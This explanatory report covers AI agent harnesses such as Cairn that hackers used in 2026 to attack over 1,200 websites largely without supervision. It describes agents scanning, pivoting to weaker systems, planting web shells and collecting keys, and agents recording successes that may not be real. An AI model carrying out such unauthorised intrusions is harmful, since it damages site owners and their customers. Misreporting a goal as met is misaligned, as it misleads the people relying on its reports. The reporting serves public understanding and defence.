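# Hackers as "AI agent babysitters": human oversight of autonomous attacks on websites, October 2026

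## What Fortune reported in October 2026

"AI agent babysitters" are hackers who start AI agents on an attack against a website and leave the agents to carry it out. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The name comes from Emily Forlini's *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, which the business magazine Fortune published on October 21, 2026. Its subheading reads, "Hackers are turning into 'AI agent babysitters' as models autonomously attack sites".

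Forlini's article centers on a hacker who began sending agents against more than 1,200 websites on September 25. Over the following weeks, the agents broke into about 100 companies, for roughly $5,000 in AI fees. Researchers Jessica Ji of Georgetown and Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois explain why such attacks have become possible and cheap. The article also covers a dispute over AI models that anyone can download, and attacks on the technology companies Hugging Face and OpenCode.

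Snorre Fagerland, principal threat researcher at the security company NorForge, found the case while scanning the web for control pages that hackers had left open to anyone. His report, *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), which he signed with his first name only, described more than 20 such pages that were probably in criminal hands. Reuters had the findings before publication. For *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), Reuters also examined the hacker's raw records and identified the victims, whom Fagerland had not named. Forlini took the figures in the Fortune article from Reuters, and Fortune added the researchers' explanation and the word "babysitters".

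### Agents, harnesses and tokens

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it can describe how to test a website for weaknesses but cannot connect to one. To turn a model into an agent, a developer wraps it in a second program, called a harness, which gives it tools, memory and tasks. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of available tools, and the model responds with the first tool to use and the input for it. The harness runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. This loop can repeat hundreds of times with nobody present, and one harness can run several agents on the same job.

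Ji told Forlini that models have become more "agentic", meaning they can use other software to finish a task where they once only produced text. PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) instead emphasizes that agents work on their own to handle tasks for people. For an autonomous attack, an agent must both use other software and work on its own. A chatbot that looks up tomorrow's weather also uses other software, but it stops after one answer, whereas an agent's loop continues after the person has left.

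The hacker behind the September campaign used an open-source harness called Cairn. According to Snorre Fagerland, Cairn can coordinate agents that investigate a target, search for weaknesses and try to break in. The operator supplies the target and the objective, then starts and watches the agents' projects from a web page called the panel. Fagerland found such panels open.

In the Fortune article, Forlini describes the hacker's AI as a combination of "DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code models". DeepSeek is a Chinese developer of language models. Claude Code is a harness rather than a model. Anthropic makes it for programming work, and it normally runs Anthropic's Claude models. People also connect other developers' models to it, so the mention of Claude Code doesn't establish which model did the hacking.

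Developers charge for a model by the token, a small unit of text that is often a word or part of one. Every step an agent takes uses tokens, because the model has to read the goal, the record so far and the latest result before it writes the next instruction. A long attack therefore uses far more tokens than a conversation does. The cost of the September campaign is counted in tokens for this reason, whereas a gang of human hackers would have received wages or a share of the takings.

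Models also differ in who controls them. A closed model, such as Claude, runs only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor and refuse use. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as those from DeepSeek, run the model on their own machines and modify it. Ji told Forlini that attackers can choose either kind.

Hackers were using AI before there were agents good enough to do this. A person could ask a chatbot for advice, try it, copy back the error message and ask again. The person was doing the harness's job by hand, so the attack could go only as fast as they could type. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), makes the same distinction between attacks that people direct with AI assistance and attacks of many steps that AI systems conduct themselves.

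Automation without AI is much older. A hacker can point a script, a fixed list of commands that runs unattended, at a million sites. But it runs the same commands on each one, and if a site isn't built the way the script's author expected, the script fails and moves on to the next. Fagerland contrasted the agents' work with that of "script kiddies", hackers' term for people who run other people's scripts without understanding them. In one intrusion, the agents found no weakness in a big company's public application, then searched records for connected systems and targeted a management page they found there. "It's not script kiddie stuff," he told Reuters, whose story also ran as Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026).

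In practice the two mix. Snorre thought that the September hacker used extensive automation to feed targets to the agents, and according to one typical task, a browser-automation tool had already checked that the shops on the list took orders. The term "autonomous attack" covers the steps that agents choose and carry out between the operator's order and the result, not how the operator got the targets.

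### The two researchers and their reasons

Ji is a senior research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. She works on its CyberAI Project and was previously a software engineer at the travel company Expedia Group, according to CSET's *Jessica Ji*. Aspen Security Forum's *Jessica Ji* lists her subjects as the overlap of AI and cybersecurity, and the testing and governance of AI systems. In July 2026 she and her colleague Andrew Lohn argued in the trade publication CyberScoop that blocking access to advanced models is not a sustainable answer to the threats they create, and that the United States needs a long-term national cybersecurity strategy; CSET's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) summarises the piece. Her position suggests that she already expected the capability to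 spread before Fortune contacted her.

She told Forlini that autonomous attacks are becoming more common, mainly because the tools have "gotten meaningfully better" over the past year or so. One reason she gave is that AI companies have trained their models to be better programmers. A model that writes code well can also read large volumes of other people's code, which is much of the work of finding a weakness. Her other reason is that models can use tools, without which they could only give advice.

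Test results fit the first reason and its timing. Irregular, a firm that runs security stress tests on leading models, gave them expert-level hacking challenges. Just Security reports that the models scored near zero until mid-2025 and reached a 60 percent success rate by late that autumn. Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* (2025) cites the firm's recollection that, 18 months earlier, models struggled with basic logic and could do only limited coding. Both reports rely on the same firm's evidence, and its challenges were tests rather than real break-ins. Axios also described a Stanford experiment in which an agent named Artemis searched for bugs in one of the engineering department's networks and did better than nine of the ten human researchers who took part.

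People disagreed for longer about whether agents could manage a whole attack. In February 2025, Fortune's *Cybersecurity pros are preparing for a new adversary* (Vasquez, 2025) warned that agents would be a challenging opponent for defenders. That October, *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025) argued that agents could already chain the parts of an operation together. Two months later, Axios still judged that "Fully autonomous AI cyberattacks remain out of reach", partly because attacks needed specialised tooling. Both could be right, since a model may be able to chain the stages together but still need purpose-built software to do so against a real target.

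That software was easy to get by the autumn of 2026. Cairn is open-source, and *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) attributed round-the-clock attacks to "a new breed of widely available AI tools". Ji's two causes both concern the models themselves. The spread of ready-made harnesses looks like a third cause, and it may explain some of the delay between the jump in test scores in late 2025 and a campaign like the one in September 2026, though that is a guess.

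Chandrasekaran told Forlini that agents can run all day and night at a "fraction of the cost of human attackers", and that this "fundamentally changes the economics of exploitation". He is an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois, where he researches security and privacy and teaches computer security, according to Coordinated Science Laboratory's *Varun Chandrasekaran*. His example was the September hacker, who paid about $50 for each successful breach (unauthorised access to a site or system). That figure is Fagerland's estimate of $5,000 divided by about 100 breaches. Chandrasekaran was citing the same estimate that Reuters published and Fortune repeated, so his remark does not confirm it.

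Most of what the two researchers contributed was also interpretation of attacks that other people had observed. Their remarks help explain why agents can now carry out such attacks, but add no evidence that the agents did what Fagerland says they did. The only evidence for that is the records that he and Reuters read. Ji did make a factual claim, that such attacks are becoming more common, but she gave no count. She did have other cases to draw on. A month earlier, *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) had relayed Anthropic's account of attackers who extracted data belonging to roughly 200 customers of a software provider, with agents doing nearly all the work.

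### Where "babysitters" comes from

The phrase "AI agent babysitters" appears in quotation marks in Fortune's subheading, without attribution. The marks may indicate a quotation, or only that the writer knew the phrase was loose. Editors often write magazine headlines and subheadings, so even Forlini may not have chosen it. It is therefore safest to credit the phrase to the subheading rather than to Ji or Chandrasekaran, and not to treat it as an expert's description.

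The word "babysitter" also fits poorly with the article's first sentence, in which Forlini wrote that the agents worked autonomously, with "no additional work required of the human hacker" once they had their task. A babysitter mostly waits but has to stay in case something goes wrong, while a hacker with nothing to do after launch could leave. Reuters' story, as Claims Journal printed it the day before, has a section headed "No Supervision Needed".

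The two descriptions don't quite contradict each other. "No additional work required" describes what the agents needed, and a hacker might watch them anyway, if only to stop them running up a bill. But Forlini's sentence is stronger than the reporting behind it. Reuters wrote that the hacker did "almost none of the work" and had handed the spree over "almost entirely" to AI. Anthropic similarly wrote "nearly all" in its account of the other case. Fortune's opening leaves out this qualification, though any babysitting would have to be part of the small share of work that the AI didn't do.

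In his boldest claim, Fagerland told Reuters that agents on the open market could complete a complex intrusion from start to finish without human intervention. An operator running hundreds of intrusions would still have to choose the targets, pay for the tokens and collect the results. Cairn can be used with or without close supervision. Snorre explains that a person can post hints while the agents work, but the agents can also get from the starting point to the goal using only what they discover themselves.

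## The campaign against 1,200 websites

In September, the Israeli firm Gambit Security reported that it had recovered a server from which criminals attacked online marketplaces, and that it had found Cairn and two other harnesses in use. Snorre Fagerland began looking for open panels after this report. He works for NorForge, which *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (Colliander, 2026) describes as a Norwegian-led security company. Fagerland points out that harnesses often come with a web interface, which their users often fail to secure.

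### How Fagerland found the panels

Fagerland used Shodan and Censys, search engines that index machines connected to the internet, to find servers that display a particular kind of control page. Most of the harnesses he found required a login, but many Cairn panels did not, and he calls Cairn one of the most neglected platforms. His first searches found a handful of open panels, and more came online as he kept scanning.

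Reuters dates the first discoveries to around October 2, a week after the campaign began. Fagerland therefore watched part of it live and had to piece together the rest. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ-агенты атаковали 1200 сайтов в четырёх странах и взломали более 100 компаний* that Fagerland reconstructed the operations from the tasks and results stored on the panels.

Those records showed visitors the targets, the weaknesses the agents had found, the passwords and access keys they had collected, and whether they had got in. One task contained the administrator login for the server where an attacker was collecting data. Antipov said the panels also seemed to let visitors interfere with the agents, but the researchers did not try it. Because the pages exposed the victims, Snorre blacked out their names and withheld the panels' addresses until someone could take the panels down.

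Some of the open panels had nothing to do with crime. A few were empty, others looked like demonstrations, and many seemed to belong to red teams, the testers whom companies hire to attack them. Those teams had left their own clients exposed. That left the panels Snorre judged likely to be malicious, about two dozen according to Reuters. It is hard to be certain about these because a hired tester and a criminal can run the same software through the same steps. There is little such doubt about the campaign against online shops, which Snorre rated malicious with high confidence. It is hard to imagine so many unrelated shops in four countries all hiring the same tester.

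The search could only find operators who were careless. All the malicious activity Snorre saw appeared to be for money, with no obvious sign of a government behind it, but he assumed that government hackers would know how to secure a dashboard. In November, Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks published *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), which describes separate attacks with Cairn against targets less obviously chosen for profit. The operators behind the October panels may therefore not be typical of everyone who used the tool.

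### The operator behind 14 panels

Snorre treated fourteen of the panels as one cluster of activity, which he labelled AIA0001, because of their similarities. The panels' tasks were in Chinese, and together they held more than 1,100 attack projects. A project in Cairn is one task with a starting point and a goal. No other operator with open panels was nearly as active.

Snorre found that the targets were mostly in the United States, Japan and Australia. A typical task also includes Canada and describes the targets as real shopping sites with traffic of 200,000 to 1.5 million, presumably in visits per month. These would be established shops, but mostly not the largest online retailers. According to Antipov, the agents usually aimed to run commands on a shop's server without logging in.

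In Snorre's assessment, the operator seems to have wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems to make money from it later. That would explain why such a large campaign left so little visible damage, since a criminal with a way back into a shop's server can wait or sell the access to someone else.

Little else is public about the operator's identity. Reports call the operator "Chinese-speaking" because the tasks were in Chinese, which doesn't establish a nationality or a location. It is also uncertain whether the operator was one person. Reuters describes "a Chinese-speaking hacker" and Colliander describes a lone hacker, while Snorre uses both "actor" and "group". The links between the panels suggest common control, but several people could have shared the panels. The number of people matters to the "babysitter" label because one person looking after more than 1,100 projects could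 give each of them far less attention than a team could.

### Projects, sites and companies

On Monday, October 19, Reuters reported attempts on more than 1,200 sites and breaches of more than 100 companies. These figures cover about three weeks, ending late in the week before publication. There is no sign that the campaign had stopped by then. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) adds that some panels stayed reachable during the investigation and that removing them depended on the companies hosting them.

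Reuters counted 1,200 sites, while NorForge counted 1,100 projects. The typical task refers to "websites" in the plural, so one project may have covered several sites. A site that was hard to breach may also have needed more than one project. The two counts may also have been made on different dates, and the operator kept adding work while Fagerland was watching. Neither Reuters nor NorForge explains the gap, but it is small, and the figures don't contradict each other because both are minimums ("over" and "more than").

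Breaches are counted in a third unit, companies. One company can own many websites, so 100 companies out of 1,200 sites isn't strictly a success rate. Radar Digital reports that NorForge estimated a success rate of about 10 percent, which would mean about 110 successes in 1,100 projects. That is close to the reported "more than 100" companies, which suggests that both numbers come from the same records and that each successful project represents roughly one company. Antipov also describes the company total as the researchers' estimate.

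Forlini's Fortune article rounds the Reuters figure to "about 100" companies, possibly because the cost estimate works out neatly only if the number of breaches is exactly 100. "More than 100" is the better figure. Some coverage gave a higher number. In the summary of *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026), the operations hit "hundreds of organizations", which fits the number of attempts better than the number of breaches.

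### The intrusion that impressed Fagerland

Fagerland, who has worked in cybersecurity for nearly three decades, singled out one break-in for Reuters. In it, the agents turned from a big company's public application to a management page elsewhere and found a subtle flaw in how that page processed data. After hours of trial and error, they reported using the flaw to make the server run malicious commands.

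However, the account of the last step relies on the agents' own report. Reuters wrote that the agents "reported" running the commands, and Antipov used the same verb. Neither names the company or mentions that anyone checked the server. The long search is still good evidence of persistence, but the public account doesn't establish that the best example of the agents' skill ended in a breach.

### What the victims confirmed

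Raphael Satter of Reuters identified the victims from the hacker's records and asked them about the breaches. NorForge was also working with Reuters to notify the companies, according to Radar Digital. The few replies are important because they are almost the only evidence in the case that does not come from the panels.

| Company | Reply to Reuters | What the reply confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Deere (farm equipment) | It took "necessary remediation actions" after the incident and had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed" | An incident, without details |
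| SharkNinja (home appliances) | The hack hit a standalone site that carried only product support information, and the company had contained the threat | A breach of a minor site |
| Cummins (engines) | It was "investigating the report of a potential cyber-attack" on a website that an outside vendor runs | Nothing yet |
| Two smaller businesses, unnamed | Both acknowledged a compromise | Two breaches |
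| The other companies in the records | No reply | Nothing either way |

Three companies confirmed a breach, and Deere confirmed an incident but did not describe it. Forlini lists Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins as companies that the agents "successfully breached", though Cummins itself did not go that far. Cummins may have been slow to answer simply because a company whose website belongs to a supplier has to ask the supplier what happened.

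SharkNinja's reply doesn't quite match the operator's task text, which described shops where customers could place orders. SharkNinja described a site that offered only product support. Perhaps the agents started at the company's shop and moved to a weaker site nearby, much as they did in the intrusion that impressed Fagerland. Or the operator may have checked the list less carefully than the task text implied. Either way, a famous company's presence on the victim list doesn't mean that the agents reached its main systems.

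The other companies' silence is weak evidence for or against an intrusion, because a company may not know that it has an intruder, or its lawyers may have told it not to comment. None of the companies that replied denied the intrusion. That is some evidence that the intrusions happened, but only a handful of companies replied, and they chose whether to answer.

### What only the agents recorded

For most of the more than 100 companies, the public evidence of a breach is an entry on a panel. Snorre reproduced one from an attack on a major US online retailer. The entry ended with "GOAL MET" and a note that the agents had injected a web shell into the site. A web shell is a small program that an intruder leaves on a server to control it from outside.

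An entry like this can be wrong, because a language model wrote it, and a model can misread a server's response and record a success that did not happen. Radar Digital notes that the groups also set their agents different criteria for finishing a job, so "complete" did not mean the same thing on every panel. The criteria were probably more uniform within the Chinese-language cluster, because the operator fed in many tasks automatically, but a met goal there could still range from a working back door to something more minor.

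NorForge checked some of the results without relying on the agents. Antipov writes that the researchers found a working web shell that would let an outsider upload files to the site of a large parts supplier. Radar Digital also mentions access tools that the researchers verified on attacked sites. Neither reports how many sites NorForge checked or how many of the checks failed, so nobody outside NorForge can work out how often the agents' records were right.

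NorForge found hundreds of passwords and keys on the panels, and an automated tool confirmed that 11 percent were valid, so at least some of what the agents recorded was real. That percentage doesn't show how many sites were breached, because it seems to cover all the panels, not only the largest cluster, and some of the keys may have been the attackers' own, like the login to the data server. Some passwords that failed the check may also have worked until their owners changed them.

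The confirmed minimum is therefore three breached companies, or four if Deere's incident was a breach. The parts supplier would add one more, unless it was among the companies that replied. The figure of more than 100 is plausible because the few outside checks described so far mostly agree with the records, but it is still an estimate based on what the agents wrote.

Even less is known about stolen data. Reuters could not establish the extent of data theft from the breaches. Deere's "no indication" describes what the company had found by mid-October, and further investigation could turn up more. If Snorre is right that the operator wanted access to exploit later, there may have been little theft to find by then. The figure of more than 100 includes every company that the agents entered, whether or not it lost customer data.

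### The other operators

The remaining panels belonged to smaller operations, some of which had come closer to stealing money. According to Reuters, one hacker stole a trove of credit card data and another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. Reuters does not report whether the robbery attempt succeeded, but its wording suggests it had not. Arghire counts at least three separate groups using Cairn for lasting access or financial theft.

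Operators continued to use agents this way, and to be careless, after the publicity. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) describes a November case in which the security company SOCRadar found another operator's server open on the internet and judged with medium confidence that Cairn agents had extracted the card numbers.

Cairn's developer, who uses the name "le1xia0" online, did not immediately answer questions from Reuters. In a post on X, the developer called Cairn a new kind of "multi-agent architecture" that "was not designed for hacking attacks", and wrote that they had not intended any harmful use.

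## How the software coordinates the agents

Cairn treats every job as a search for a route from a starting point, called the origin, to a goal. The operator sets both. On the project's page, oritera's *Cairn*, the developer describes the software as having "no roles, no workflows". Nobody assigns the agents roles such as researcher or tester, and nobody lists the steps in advance.

The agents work out the steps on a shared board, where they post facts and intents. Snorre defines a fact as something an agent has discovered and an intent as what it has decided to do next. The operator can add hints to the board, and every agent on the project can use both the hints and the facts.

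SourcePulse's *Cairn by oritera*, a summary on a site that tracks open-source software, describes each agent's work as a loop of four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. The agent reads the board, works out what the entries mean for the goal, picks something to try and tries it. It then posts what it found, and Cairn creates new tasks from what is now on the board, so the agents can go on for hours without orders. Claims Journal reported that a successful intrusion in the September campaign typically took around 23 hours.

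The agents coordinate only through the board and don't send each other messages. SourcePulse calls this stigmergy, a biologists' term for the way ants coordinate by leaving scent trails that other ants follow.

Programmers have used shared boards like this, called blackboards, for decades. *An Accidental Blackboard*, a September 2026 essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, traces them to Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system described in 1980. Hearsay-II had separate modules for syllables, words and phrases, and each posted its guesses on the blackboard for the others to use. The essay's author, who used a blackboard in university research on agents, considers blackboards a very effective way to coordinate independent problem solvers with a single goal.

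Each module in Hearsay-II could do only the job its programmers had built it for. A language model can attempt almost any job someone can describe in words, so Cairn does not need roles. Any agent can take up any intent, including one nobody had thought of when the project began.

### A slow web page, step by step

Suppose that a town library's catalogue page takes nine seconds to load. The library gives the agents the page's address and a test copy of the site that they are free to change. That is the origin. The goal is to find the cause and get the test copy to load in under two seconds. Three agents start work, and by the end the board might look like this:

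| Intent | Fact that the agent posts afterwards | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Time each part of the loading | The server takes 8 of the 9 seconds before it sends anything | The delay is on the server |
| Measure the images | The images take 0.4 seconds | Dead end |
| Check how busy the server is | The processor is almost idle | Overload is unlikely |
| Time the database | All requests to the database finish in 0.2 seconds | Dead end |
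| Look for requests to outside services | The server waits 7.5 seconds for a supplier of book-cover pictures that never answers | Probable cause |
| Switch off that request on the test copy | The page loads in 1.5 seconds | Goal met |

The agents can post the first three intents straight away, because slow pages often have one of these causes and none of the checks depends on another. The later intents are based on the facts. One agent found that the server takes eight seconds to respond, and another found that its processor is idle during that time. Any agent that reads both entries can conclude that the server is probably waiting for something. It can then propose checking the database and the outside services, the two things a web server most often waits for.

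The agents can also drop a dead end without an order from the operator. Once the board shows that the images take 0.4 seconds, an agent can work out that deleting them all would still leave the page at 8.6 seconds, so it has no reason to propose shrinking them. The entry stays on the board so that nobody measures them again. A failed attempt can also help the search. The check for overload didn't find the cause, but it gave the agents more reason to look for something the server was waiting for.

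Cairn can draw a project as a graph, with lines running from the origin through the facts and intents towards the goal. Snorre published the graph of the attack on a major US online retailer, and some of its paths stop short of the goal, as is normal for this kind of search. In the library's project, two of the six intents were dead ends, and a harder problem would probably have many more.

A librarian who remembered that the page slowed down after a change of picture supplier could post that as a hint. The agents would then probably check the outside services first and skip most of the table.

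The project ends when an agent judges that the facts satisfy the goal. Here they do after the last test, because the page loads in 1.5 seconds, which is under two, and the agents have found the cause. They don't tidy up the images to make the page load a little faster, because nobody asked for that.

### Scripts and single conversations

A fixed script could do some of this job. Its author might have it measure the images, the server load and the database, because those are the usual causes. On the library's page, it would find nothing wrong with any of them and stop. The author could add a check for outside services, but only after a person had found that it was needed. For the usual causes, the script would still be faster and cheaper than agents, and its mistakes would be easier to trace because it would do the same thing every time.

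A single agent in one long conversation can adapt as Cairn's agents do, using the result of the first check to choose the second. For a problem as small as the library's, it would probably do just as well, and a shared board would be unnecessary.

The difference grows with the length of the job. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and in a single conversation the instructions, failed attempts and long tool responses all use up that space. When it runs out, the harness has to cut or summarise the earlier text, and a detail from the third hour may be gone by the tenth. A board keeps the short result, such as "the images take 0.4 seconds", without the pages of measurements behind it, so an agent that joins late can read the results and start work.

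Language models also tend to stray from their task in long conversations. In *基于大语言模型的多智能体自动渗透测试框架构建与评估*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied language models in penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They write that a model can interrupt a test or make it fail by drifting off the test's path or by hallucinating, meaning that it makes something up and carries on as if it were true.

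Their remedy was also to put more structure around the model, but their system, LangPentest, has four fixed parts, which generate tasks, carry them out, manage experience from earlier work and adjust the plan. It completed more of the benchmark tasks than AutoGPT and PentestGPT, two earlier agent systems. This supports the idea that the software around a model affects how well it does on a long job, but it isn't evidence that Cairn's board is better than a design with fixed parts. LangPentest did best with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The models available to attackers in late 2026 are much stronger, so they may drift less often.

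The board also lets agents work in parallel, to a limited extent. Three agents can run the library's first three checks at the same time, and because each agent posts its intent before acting, the others can see which ideas are already being worked on. But no agent can test the removal of the picture request until another has found that request. Adding agents helps most when there are many independent leads, as on a large company's network, and least when each step depends on the one before.

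The board also makes recovery easier. If the program running one agent crashes, the project loses that agent's current attempt but keeps every fact already posted, and a replacement can read the board and take over the unfinished intent. When the whole job runs in a single conversation, the same crash may end it unless the harness has saved the conversation. The board can also help the project recover from a bad idea. An agent that has spent two hours on the database may keep working on it because its conversation is full of database details. A new agent sees only a line or two about the database and may well choose something else.

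### Errors on the board

All of this depends on the facts being true. SourcePulse describes facts as objective, confirmed findings, but according to the summary, the agents observe, decide and act, and a language model can be confidently wrong about what it has observed. If the agent that checked the library's server did so at three in the morning, when nobody was using the catalogue, it would post that the processor was almost idle. That would be accurate for that hour but misleading about the afternoon, when the page was slow. The other agents would rule out overload and could spend the rest of the project looking for other causes.

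A mistake like this on the board can mislead every agent, including those that start later and never see the measurement behind the entry, whereas in a single conversation it misleads only one. Short entries save space but make the problem worse by omitting context, as "the processor is almost idle" leaves out the time of day. A second agent could still catch the error if it found contrary evidence, such as slow responses that matched the library's busy hours. This is an advantage of having several agents, but an agent will check an entry only if it doubts it, and the board is meant to save agents from repeating each other's work. A mistaken hint from the operator could spread in the same way.

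An agent can also misread an error message and record the correct solution as a failure, which gives the other agents good reason to avoid it. The project may then run for hours on worse ideas, which looks much like persistence to an observer.

An agent can meet a poorly worded goal without fixing the problem. In the library's project, the test copy might load in 1.5 seconds, under the two-second limit, only because the browser had stored the page during the previous attempt. The agent would mark the goal as met and stop, and the real page would be as slow as before. A more careful goal would require three fast loads in a browser with nothing stored. How far anyone can trust a completed project therefore depends partly on how the operator worded the goal and partly on whether anything other than a model checks that the goal was met.

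In a capture-the-flag contest, the organisers hide a secret string on each target, and competitors submit it to prove that they got in. This exposes an agent that wrongly concludes that it got in, because it has no string to submit or submits the wrong one. A shop on the open internet has no such string, so the "GOAL MET" entries on the criminal panels are weaker evidence of success than a contest score.

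### A general tool with a record in security

Cairn was the only entrant to solve all 54 problems in a hackathon for AI penetration testing held by Tencent, the Chinese internet company, according to SourcePulse. Its developers had first run the complete system on the morning of the contest. They had not trained or tuned it for the contest, and gave it no specialised security tools or library of reference documents to search.

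This is good evidence that a general design can handle security problems without much preparation. It is harder to tell how much of the result came from the board and how much from the language model, since other teams may have used different models. Contest problems also have known solutions, and no defender is trying to remove the competitor from the system. Other teams' work is easy to find too. SourcePulse's *Tsec-Hackathon by Yeti-791* describes an official collection of the winning teams' material, with links to leading entrants' open-source projects.

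The contest was one lawful use. Another is professional testing, which seemed to account for many of the open panels. The agents appeal to hired testers much as they do to criminals, because they can search a client's systems overnight and leave a record of what they tried.

Cairn's structure supports le1xia0's statement that the software was not designed for hacking attacks. An origin, a goal and a board are not specific to hacking, and the library could use them for its slow page. On oritera's page, the developer also lists mathematical proof among the problems that suit Cairn. Snorre, who had no reason to defend the software, thinks "autonomous penetration testing engine" is not an entirely accurate description because Cairn's purpose is more general.

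But breaking into computers was always an expected use. The introduction to the code, titled *Cairn*, links to le1xia0's X account and presents AI penetration testing as "a proven one" among the problems Cairn can solve, and the other uses as possibilities. The project page's example of a goal is getting a shell, which means gaining the ability to run commands on the target. The most natural reading of the statement is that le1xia0 built a general tool, demonstrated it on authorised break-ins and objects to unauthorised ones.

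Only the owner's permission separates a test from an attack. An origin and a goal can fully describe a target without showing whether its owner agreed to the test. SourcePulse relays a warning that people may use Cairn only with explicit authorisation. The warning makes the operator responsible, and it did not stop the operators Snorre found.

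## What the human operator still does

A person attacking a website can hand some of the work to AI agents and keep the rest. The work includes choosing the target, setting the goal, finding a way in, correcting mistakes and deciding what to take. If the motive is money, it also includes turning the access or data into cash. The word "babysitter" implies that agents do nearly all of this while a person supervises them.

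The operator could also be described as a manager, who decides what the work is for, judges the results and approves the important steps, or as an absent employer, who gives an order, pays the bill and goes away. A person started each of the five attacks compared here, but some attacks, such as the one on Hugging Face that PBS News described, have no criminal operator.

### Four degrees of supervision

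An operator can supervise agents more or less closely:

1. The operator directs each step, reading every result and giving the next order.
2. The operator approves at checkpoints. The agents work alone in between, but at a few fixed points they stop and wait for permission.
3. The operator sets a task and gives occasional hints. The agents never have to wait for one.
4. The operator sets a task and leaves.

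An attack that needs orders or approvals stops when the operator falls asleep. An attack that only benefits from hints carries on.

In the earliest of the five cases, the operator was closely involved. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then demanded money to keep it private. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal wrote a standing file of preferred methods and target priorities for Claude Code, then worked with it during live break-ins. Anthropic wrote three months later that humans in this operation had been "very much still in the loop". Of the four degrees, "directing each step" is the closest fit, though it slightly overstates the operator's role because Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access devices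 by itself.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a campaign in which human operators approved key steps rather than directing the AI agents constantly. The group, which Anthropic believes was working for the Chinese state, targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. The operators chose the targets, and Claude Code agents investigated them without guidance. The agents needed approval before they moved from investigating to breaking in, and again before they used stolen passwords to go deeper into a network. A person also had the final say on which data to take and keep. In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

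Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example it gave, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes on review. If the shorter reviews went with the shorter jobs, the operator contributed about 3 to 5 percent of the combined time.

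Anthropic's overall figure for the human share is higher, at 10 to 20 percent of the effort, presumably because it includes choosing targets and starting campaigns. Even that could be too low, because Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. The estimate would miss any hours the group spent planning or reading stolen documents without Claude.

The next operator knew much less about hacking. In June 2026, the research group OALABS published *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, about an attacker who had taken over a server belonging to a friend of the group and launched attacks from it. Because the attacker ran Claude Code and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI's Codex on that server, the friend could recover the agents' complete session logs. The logs included the attacker's instructions, the models' reasoning, and evidence of breaches at at least 14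 companies. The attacker had copied Claude Code from a software developer's server instead of installing it.

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes the researchers' finding that the attacker often gave only vague instructions and let Claude fill in the gaps. Claude researched the exposed services, looked for weaknesses, wrote the attack code, checked that it had got in and collected the data. OALABS recovered more than 1,000 sessions, or over 70 for each company known to be breached. Many of them must have been for other targets or for building tools, but the attacker still seems to have kept coming back with new requests. This case fits the third degree best, although the attacker's follow-ups were probably new tasks more often than useful hints.

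The other two cases show little sign that anyone supervised the agents once they had started. Unit 42 investigated an operator in Zhuhai, China, who uses the names knaithe and KnYuan. On May 7, 2026, knaithe gave a task to an agent running a DeepSeek model in the Hermes Agent harness. Unit 42 recovered no further instructions from that session.

The agent began with Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and listed 84 servers that ran it. One looked vulnerable, but its settings blocked the attack. The agent decided that Langflow was not worth more effort, compared ten families of products and moved on to n8n, a workflow tool with 25,209 installations in China alone. It sampled about 100 of those and found three that ran vulnerable versions, but could not get into them either. It then tried more than 50 others, and the recovered record ends without a breach.

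Unit 42 calls this a functional end-to-end capability, but that overstates the result, since the agent did not break into any target. The session is better evidence for the narrower claim that an agent can drop a failing plan and choose new targets without a person telling it to.

According to Claims Journal, the Cairn operator of September 2026 sketched the preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters, the equivalent of a short paragraph in English. The task feed was largely automated, so the operator may not have typed most of the individual tasks.

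The size of the campaign also limits how closely one person could have watched it. The operator's panels held more than 1,100 projects after about three weeks, or more than 50 new projects a day. Reviewing each project once for ten minutes would have taken almost nine hours a day, weekends included. Reviewing each one four times, as the espionage group did, would have taken about 35 hours a day. A team could have done that, but it seems more likely that one person read only the hundred or so successful projects, which would have taken less than an hour a day. It is unclear how many hints the operator gave. The case belongs at the fourth degree, though there is some chance it was the third.

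### Who did which job

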